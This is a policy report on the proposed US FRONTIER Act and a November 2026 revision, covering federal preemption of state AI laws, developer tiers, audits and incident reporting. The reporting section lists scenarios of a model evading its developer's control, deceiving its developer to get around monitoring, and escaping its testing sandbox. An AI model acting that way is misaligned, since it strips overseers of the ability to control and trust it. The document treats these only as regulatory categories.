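# The November 2026 House plan to let federal officials order corrections at frontier AI developers while keeping stronger state laws

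## What Trahan proposed in November 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

The FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) is a proposed United States law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Six members of the House of Representatives, three from each party, introduced it on 23 July 2026. On 19 November, one of the six, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released revised provisions in a section-by-section summary, which describes each part of a bill in order and in ordinary prose. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, her office promised that the full bill text would follow, but none appears to have come out by early December.

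Trahan's revision would make two main changes. First, federal officials could order a developer of the most powerful models to make a specific correction, such as a change to its safeguards or monitoring, when the developer has failed to reduce risk adequately. This report calls that a corrective order. Second, federal rules would become a national minimum and leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the July bill would have overridden some of them.

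A summary is not binding, and it can omit wording that lawyers would later dispute. The July bill shows how much such wording can matter. One of its central terms is "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to mass casualties or enormous property damage. The bill text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) posted in July excludes risk from information that a model outputs if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A company facing a corrective order would look to exceptions like these first, so the reach of the November power will depend on whether Trahan's text keeps them.

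### Whose proposal it is

Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the lead committee for the bill. Her partner on the July version, Representative Jay Obernolte, is a California Republican who chairs the Research and Technology Subcommittee of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In June the Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to write the federal government's AI standards office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

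The two had already worked together on a much larger draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June. The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported. Four colleagues joined them in July:

- Scott Franklin, Republican of Florida
- Erin Houchin, Republican of Indiana
- Scott Peters, Democrat of California
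- Suhas Subramanyam, Democrat of Virginia

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) names Obernolte as the sponsor of the July bill, H.R. 9925, and Trahan as one of its five original cosponsors. Trahan's office alone released the November revision, calling it "her updated" act. A cosponsor cannot rewrite a bill after its introduction, so H.R. 9925 keeps its 23 July text until a committee or the full House votes to change it.

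It would therefore be a mistake to call the November revision "bipartisan" just because the July bill was. It is also far from clear that the Republican sponsors would support the revision. One argument for the July bill was that the whole country would have a single set of rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presented the bill as a national framework, and the sponsors' summary for Ripon Advance promised uniform standards that would avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Trahan's revision would let state rules continue to differ wherever a state wants more than the federal minimum.

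Two other House proposals are easy to confuse with the FRONTIER Act but are not part of it. Also on 19 November, Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) published an outline for an AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Another AI draft from Trahan, the CLAIM Act, concerns who is liable when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) cause harm, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

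### What a frontier model is

In everyday use, "frontier" AI means the most advanced AI at the time. A law needs a more precise definition, and the July bill uses a count of arithmetic operations.

Developers train a modern AI model with software that processes an enormous amount of text, images or other data and gradually adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the model's outputs. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of calculations, or operations, it takes. The July bill sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, according to the account that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) published alongside it. The model must also be general-purpose, meaning able to do many kinds of task, which excludes a system that only predicts the weather or only reads X-rays. Later fine-tuning, meaning further training that adapts a finished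 model, counts toward the total.

A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip running without a break would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Fifty thousand chips would need about 23 days at full speed, but in practice more like two months, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. A university department or a small start-up is therefore very unlikely to cross the threshold by accident.

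The method's weakness is that it measures the operations used to train a model rather than what the model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay outside the law. The law might also cover a mediocre model because its training was wasteful. The advantage for lawmakers is that a company can calculate the number before it starts training. Dangerous abilities are harder to define, since they may show up only when the trained model is tested, and experts can disagree about the results.

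A company that crosses the threshold is a frontier developer. The July bill sorts frontier developers into three tiers by computing power, revenue and AI spending, and gives the higher tiers more duties. "Not every AI developer should be regulated the same way," Franklin said in the statement that Ripon Advance printed.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on Article VI of the US Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a certain subject. Courts can also find preemption that isn't written in the statute, when nobody could obey both laws at once, when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for the states. A bill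 that doesn't address state law therefore leaves judges to decide whether it preempts any.

When Congress does address the states, it has two basic options. It can set a floor, a federal minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so employers in a state with a higher minimum must pay the state's figure. Or Congress can set a ceiling, a federal rule that states may not exceed. Nutrition labels on packaged food are close to that model, because a state cannot require a panel that differs from the federal one.

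Suppose a federal rule requires AI developers to keep safety test records for five years, while State A requires ten years and State B requires two. If the federal rule is a floor, developers must keep the records for ten years in State A and five in State B. If it is a ceiling, it overrides State A's law, and the requirement is five years in both states.

State B ends up with five years either way, so the dispute is only about State A, which wants to go further than Congress did. State A's law can matter well beyond its borders, because a company that trains one model and sells it everywhere has little reason to keep two sets of records and may keep all of them for ten years. People who favor ceilings object that this lets one state legislature make policy for the entire country. Opponents reply that a ceiling locks in whatever Congress agreed on, in a field where a rule can be out of date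 within a year, and that a ceiling is worst when the federal standard is weak.

Statutes often set a federal ceiling, which state laws may not exceed, on some subjects and leave states free to act on others. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill had a narrower ceiling. The November revision would replace that ceiling with a floor, which state laws could exceed.

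### How far the bill has come

Members of Congress often first publish a bill as a discussion draft, which has no number or official standing, so that companies, advocacy groups and other lawmakers can object to it before a vote. Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, objected to parts of the June discussion draft. Purser later credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for a stronger proposal with narrower preemption, in a statement that Trahan's office circulated with the July bill and Capitol Releases archived.

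A member then introduces the bill by filing it, a clerk gives it a number, and the Speaker of the House refers it to one or more committees. H.R. 9925 went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Each committee considers the parts within its jurisdiction, and the Speaker may set a time limit for the second committee.

The next step is markup, a meeting where the committee goes through the text, votes on amendments and decides whether to send the bill to the full House. Most bills never reach markup. The committee's chair, who belongs to the majority party, controls the agenda and can decline to schedule a bill without giving a reason.

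H.R. 9925 has remained at this stage. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026) showed only its introduction and referral, both on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on 24 August that Subramanyam wanted a markup in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add language on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside the systems where its developer is testing it. On 1 September, Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take up the bill, calling existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (Whitford, 2026). On 16 September, she and Beyer appealed directly to House leaders, as her office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders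 to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). No markup of the bill appears to have followed.

A committee cannot vote on the November revision until Trahan publishes legislative text. Once she does, she could introduce it as a new bill. As a member of Energy and Commerce, she could also offer it at a markup of H.R. 9925 as an amendment that replaces the July text with hers, though she would need a majority on a committee that Republicans control. Or she could try to have the provisions added to a larger bill that is already moving through Congress.

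A bill that clears committee goes to the House floor, where it normally needs a simple majority. House leaders can use a faster procedure for measures with broad support, but it requires two-thirds of those voting. The bill then goes through the Senate's own committees and floor vote, and in practice most legislation there needs 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If the Senate changes the bill, the two chambers must agree on identical wording and pass it again. The bill then goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto.

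Bills that have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapse. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, 45 days after Trahan released her summary. H.R. 9925 would have to get through every remaining stage by then, and the revision would first have to become a bill. Otherwise the sponsors will need to introduce their proposals again in the next Congress, under new numbers.

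## The push to override state AI laws and the first House draft, December 2025 to June 2026

When Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June 2026, Congress had already tried and failed twice to override state AI laws. It had passed no safety rules for frontier models, so the only American laws written specifically for those models came from the states. Any federal bill had to settle what would happen to those state laws. Technology companies wanted one national rulebook and had little reason to accept new federal duties unless the state laws were overridden. Unions, consumer advocates and many AI safety groups feared losing existing state laws in exchange for federal ones that might be weak.

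Three state legislatures had passed laws on frontier models, which mostly make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents:

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027
- Illinois's SB 315, which lawmakers passed in May 2026 and which still awaited the governor's signature when the House draft came out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*

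### Two failures in Congress

Republicans first tried to override state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package of summer 2025. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its backers shortened it to five years to seek a compromise. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the package, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

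That margin probably overstates how many senators oppose every kind of preemption. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". A senator could vote against that and still accept preemption in exchange for real federal rules. Obernolte had supported the moratorium, according to Bullock, and then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a new bill.

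Supporters made a second attempt that autumn, when they tried to attach preemption to the defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. On 20 November the AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions, urged House members to oppose any such provision and called it "outrageous" that technology companies were trying again only months after the Senate vote. This attempt also failed. President Trump wanted preemption too, and declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

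### Trump's order of 11 December 2025

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump's order of 11 December relied on lawsuits, federal money and a request for legislation. The Federal Register published the full text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The state law would stay in force unless a judge agreed.

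The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to a federal broadband program's remaining money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for grounds for preemption in their existing powers. The FCC was to look at disclosure rules for AI models, and the FTC was to look at state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

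Section 8 of the order concerns Congress. It assigned two White House advisers to draft a law that would set one federal policy and preempt conflicting state laws. Their draft was not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on these subjects:

- child safety
- computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI
- other topics that the administration might add later

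These exceptions limit only what the two advisers could propose to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. The list also omits frontier safety, so neither part of the order protected a law such as SB 53.

In its March 2026 National Policy Framework for AI, the White House urged Congress not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. The White House then began to worry more about security. In April the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and in early June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the House draft's focus on frontier oversight "would have seemed discordant" without that shift.

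### The three-year bar in the June draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft of 4 June, covers frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Most of the opposition was to section 121, which takes up less than three of the draft's 269 pages.

Under section 121, no state or local government could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce any law or regulation" that was "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The phrase "continue in effect" extended the ban to existing laws, and "any artificial intelligence model" extended it to models of every size. The draft's federal safety duties applied only to developers of frontier models, so a state law on how companies train smaller models would have been blocked with no federal safety rule to replace it.

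"Development" covered everything a developer does to a model before making it available for use, including setting the goals of training, training the model, fine-tuning it, testing it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The release decision is where a state would most want to step in. Because the definition included that decision, a state could not have used a law aimed specifically at AI development to require a developer to hold back a model that failed a safety test.

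The draft would not have overridden state laws of general applicability, meaning laws that apply to AI companies in the same way as to anyone else, or common-law remedies such as product liability claims. It also exempted state laws on what happens after a model is deployed, including how companies offer and use products built on it. States could still have used the enforcement powers the draft gave them. The ban on state laws would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, and the draft's system of outside audits had the same three-year limit.

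In return, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, report critical safety incidents, and undergo audits by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) every six months. Each violation could have cost them up to $1 million, and each further day it continued would have counted as a new violation.

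### Which state laws would have gone

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a companion document, sorted the state laws into groups and listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among those the draft would "federalize". Congress would write similar duties into federal law, and state attorneys general could help enforce the federal version.

A second group of laws would simply be preempted. It included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of the state's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. The office objected that AB 2013 has no size threshold and so burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. It preferred voluntary federal standards for watermarking to a mandate.

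Roll Call pointed out that the bill makes no distinction between "federalize" and "preempt", though the first sounds friendlier. A state could no longer enforce or strengthen a law that Congress had federalized. The draft would also have dropped some of the state laws' content. For example, New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while the draft allowed 15 days in most cases. The labels also seem to have confused people. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said the draft would not override Illinois's SB 315, which Trahan's office had listed as federalized.

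It was also unclear how many other laws the bar would reach, because many state laws do not separate development from deployment. For example, a state law on chatbots offered to children would seem to regulate deployment. But if the only practical way to comply is to retrain the model, a company could argue that the law regulates development.

Bullock thought courts would often accept that argument. No existing federal statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no direct precedent, but judges have tended to look at what a state law does as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. On similar reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to override Colorado's law on automated decisions and parts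 of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. State laws on child safety in chatbots might or might not survive.

This is a prediction about how courts would read untested wording, and the exception for deployed products would have given states a good argument against it. But the list from Trahan's office lends the prediction some support. The office counted part of a watermarking law as regulation of development, even though watermarking concerns what a product puts out after release. If the sponsors read their own clause that broadly, companies would probably do the same in court. Bullock suggested that an amendment limiting the bar to frontier safety laws would have won over many of the draft's opponents.

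### The sponsors' case for one standard

Obernolte and Trahan explained their reasons in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a joint opinion article published by Bloomberg Government on the day of the release. They credited California, New York and Illinois with "serious work" but argued that the risks cross state lines, because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all 50. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote. They also argued that developers need to know the rules before they invest and should not have to work through dozens of legal regimes. Finally, they thought a framework written by both parties would be more likely to survive a change of Congress or president.

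The zip code argument supports a federal minimum, which would protect people in states that have no AI law, but not a ceiling that would stop California from requiring more. Only the argument about dozens of legal regimes supports a ceiling, and Republican backers stressed that one. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Houchin warned of falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". It is debatable how serious that problem was in June 2026, at least for frontier safety, since only three states had passed frontier safety laws and the three were very similar. Supporters of a ceiling could reply that it makes sense to act before the other 47 legislatures write their own.

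Trahan's office also argued that the three-year limit would force Congress to "remain engaged" and revisit the question as the technology changed. It added that the system would not depend entirely on Washington, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' confidential safety reports and could sue under the federal law. The office called this joint enforcement cooperative federalism and compared it to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is awkward for a bill with a ceiling, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits on factories and power plants than the federal ones.

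The bill text also weakens the claim about joint enforcement. If a state had sued a developer for breaking the audit rules and the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have been paused, and it could have resumed only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. States could therefore have stepped in when federal officials did nothing, but would have had little recourse if those officials brought a weak case or settled cheaply.

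### Who welcomed the draft and who rejected it

Technology trade groups were the most supportive of the draft. Linda Moore of TechNet, which represents technology executives, hoped it would advance national rules and avoid conflicting state ones. Craig Albright of the software industry group BSA (2026) called it "credible and substantive". NetChoice supported the effort in general, but its policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" and worried that sharing data with auditors would endanger trade secrets.

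House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the draft the day it came out. In *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), its co-chairs, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The following Tuesday, Lieu told reporters that it left out too many issues, and he promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

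Union leaders Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants were blunter. They wrote "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called the draft a giveaway to a handful of trillion-dollar companies.

On 18 June, unions, consumer advocates and civil society groups sent congressional leaders a joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). More than 130 groups signed it, including the Service Employees International Union and Common Cause, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026). The signers conceded that the draft's transparency rules and worker training were worthwhile, but argued that Congress could pass those on their own merits at any time. Procedurally it could, but the argument is less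 convincing politically, since Republican sponsors had little reason to back the new duties without preemption. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen questioned whether the government would have enough staff to enforce the law, and said that without them "it's just words on paper."

AI safety groups liked much of the frontier title but still opposed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, and defended the use of outside auditors. But he did not think this was enough to justify preemption, and argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group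 had begun running advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, before the draft came out.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project went further, telling the Washington Examiner that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". The text seems to contradict this, since it would have introduced daily fines and federal audits every six months. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet introduced, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because of its preemption clause.

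Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also objected, calling federal preemption a "non-starter". Roy and Lieu probably mattered more to the bill's prospects than the 130 groups, because the sponsors were two fairly junior members who needed votes from both parties and had no visible support from either party's leaders. White House support was also uncertain. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

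Bullock also found that the draft did not clearly require a developer to act if an IVO judged its safeguards inadequate. The government could fine a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a company that hired an auditor and provided the records might be free to ignore the auditor's advice. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix this in a later version.

### What changed by July

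The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. They narrowed the bar on state laws, but where it applied, states still could not set stricter rules than the federal ones. They also replaced the draft's two revenue thresholds, $50 million and $500 million, with the three tiers of developer, and kept the IVO's review of safeguards for the top tier.

The July bill narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk by requiring the deaths or damage to come from a single incident, which the June draft had not done. It also added an exception for harm that a model causes together with other software.

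The largest addition was the emergency order, a power to suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The June draft gave federal officials no veto over a model's release and relied on audits, fines and court injunctions. An emergency order would not cover the gap Bullock had found, where an auditor judges a company's safeguards inadequate but no disaster is imminent. Trahan's corrective order, proposed in November, is meant for that situation.

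## The July 2026 FRONTIER Act: who is covered, what they report and who checks them

Sections 2 to 7 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July bill, require developers of frontier models to disclose how they assess risk and to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department. The largest developers must also hire an outside body to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Sections 8 and 9, which cover emergency orders and the override of state laws, use the same definitions.

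### Catastrophic risk, and how much of it is acceptable

The definition of catastrophic risk combines a size test with a list of causes. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing at least one of these things:

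- giving help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Some very large harms fall outside this definition. "Property" includes intangible property but not the value of shares, so a stock market crash would not count. Harm that builds up slowly would not count either. If a model acting on its own defrauded 100,000 people of $20,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but the risk would qualify only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Parshall (2026), in *Congress moves at tech pace*, guessed that the sponsors had set the thresholds "as low as they think they can get away with". Parshall runs the Canary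 Institute for AI Policy and broadly supports the bill.

The July bill's standard for how much catastrophic risk may remain after safeguards is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means mitigation good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this as the benchmark for the assessments that IVOs carry out.

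This is a cost-benefit test, and it could permit more danger than the word "acceptable" suggests. A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 100,000 people would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, somewhat less than federal agencies commonly assume, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The model would pass the test if it brought $5 billion a year in benefits.

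The bill doesn't require this exact arithmetic. An assessor could give extra weight to the largest disasters, or distrust any estimate of the odds of something that has never happened. Federal officials could also set minimum requirements for how assessors do the work. But the definition leaves a lot unsettled, including whose benefits count and whether a company's own profits count as benefits.

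The test also compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. In an ordinary negligence case, a court can ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Under the July bill's test, a company with a very valuable model could leave out a cheap and effective safeguard and still pass, because the model's benefits would outweigh its risk even without the safeguard.

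### The three tiers

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model. Its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months determine whether it is in a higher tier, and companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; incident reports |
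| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; annual compliance audit; quarterly summary of risks from internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

A company recalculates both totals on the first day of each month and includes its affiliates. AI spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company's accountants classify it. The definition does not mention the cost of running finished models for customers, which can be very large for a popular chatbot.

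OpenAI almost certainly belongs in the top tier. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to audited figures obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron, verified by the Financial Times and summarized in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Much of the $34 billion went on computing for customers, but if even a third went on development, OpenAI passed the $10 billion mark that year alone.

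Anthropic almost certainly belongs there too. It needs only $10 billion of development spending over three years to qualify. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company made an operating loss in that quarter, so its costs were above $17 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, but that money counts toward the threshold only once the company has paid or incurred it.

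Google and Meta each have revenue of well over $100 billion a year and have spent tens of billions of dollars on AI, so they should also qualify, bringing the total to four. Parshall puts the top tier at "roughly five companies". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also covers five leading developers, though Epoch, a research group, chose them for study without applying the bill's tests.

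The fifth may be Elon Musk's xAI, but its own sales are small compared with those of the other four, so its tier could depend on how much revenue from Musk's other businesses counts. Laws of this kind usually define affiliates as companies that control one another directly or indirectly, but the July definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". A literal reading would therefore exclude a parent company that owns its AI lab directly. A court might well read the definition more broadly, and the drafting problem would be easy to fix. Microsoft and Amazon almost certainly meet both financial tests, so their tier depends on whether each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

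A company must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls this a loophole, because a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sells anything. King would put a company in the top tier if it met either test.

Parshall is more satisfied with the July bill because its lowest tier has no revenue minimum. Parshall had complained that the June draft's revenue thresholds would let a rich laboratory without sales train frontier models without any obligations. Parshall called this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence reached a $32 billion valuation while publishing almost nothing about its work. Parshall expects the July bill to reveal what Sutskever has been doing.

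A developer must report on a new model only when it deploys the model, meaning when it makes the model available to others. A company with less than $50 million in revenue is exempt from the requirements for a framework, an audit and a summary of internal risks, however much it spends. A laboratory that releases and sells nothing would therefore have to give the government only incident reports, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world.

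The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run most of this system. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but could not lower them. The power to raise them is useful because training runs keep getting bigger, and Epoch AI has pointed out that a fixed computing threshold will cover a large and growing number of models.

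The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider gains in training efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold, but it only allows the threshold to be raised. King and Parshall both want the threshold to be adjustable downward. King would also cover models that score high on tests of dangerous abilities.

### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that applies to all its frontier models. The framework explains how the company sets thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. It also covers how the company responds to incidents, uses outside experts, and protects model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run the model.

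The company chooses its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary sets. Its promises are legally enforceable because it must "comply with" the framework it publishes. It must review the framework every year and can change it, but it must publish a justification within 30 days after any significant change. A company could therefore drop an inconvenient promise before explaining why, provided that the rest of the framework still met the federal minimum.

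Each year a large developer must hire a third party to audit whether it has substantially followed its framework. The auditor does not need a federal license but must have relevant expertise. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the findings. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

This audit checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is any good, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year. King compares the auditor to a professor who glances at a student's answer to check that it addresses the question, without working out whether the argument is sound. Only companies in the top tier have the quality of their frameworks reviewed.

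Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions, and any catastrophic risk assessments the developer made under its framework. Developers in the lowest tier need no framework, so they may have no assessments to report. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and send the Under Secretary the full version. It may not knowingly make false statements in the report.

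Developers often run their newest models on their own work, such as writing code, for weeks or months before releasing them. Large developers must send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the Under Secretary accepts.

**Incident reports.** All three tiers must report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. This replaces the June draft's usual 15-day limit. There are four kinds of incident:

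- someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorization
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior

As Parshall notes, only the second kind requires harm. Parshall reads "loss of control" as covering every model that breaks out of its sandbox, the sealed-off system where a developer tests it. But the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a company could argue that it never lost control of a model that escaped for two minutes before an engineer shut it down. Parshall has asked the sponsors to write the broader reading into the text.

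If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to even one person, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours. The 72-hour duty to report to Commerce applies "except as provided" in this 24-hour rule, so a company could argue that it has to report the most urgent incidents only to law enforcement. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended that exemption.

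An incident report needs to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, though the Under Secretary may require more by regulation. Parshall objects that the office would have no power to investigate, such as by demanding documents, and contrasts it with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence after a plane crash. The objection is mostly right, but the Under Secretary could order a special IVO assessment of a top-tier company after an incident and obtain the supporting material. The Under Secretary would have no equivalent power over companies in the lower tiers.

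Employees could also report incidents confidentially, since the system must accept reports from members of the public. But the bill omits the whistleblower protections that were in the sponsors' June draft, so it would not protect employees from being fired for using the system.

**Registration.** Large developers must pay a fee and file a yearly statement with the Under Secretary that names their main owners and contacts. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering. The penalty is $10,000 a day. The Under Secretary publishes a list of registered companies, but registration does not involve any judgment about safety.

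The maximum penalty for violating the other duties is $1 million per violation per day, as in the June draft. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general can sue to collect it. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so a single violation at the maximum rate would cost it about eight minutes of revenue per day. But a company could commit several violations at once, and a court could also issue an injunction requiring it to comply.

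### An office with many duties and no budget

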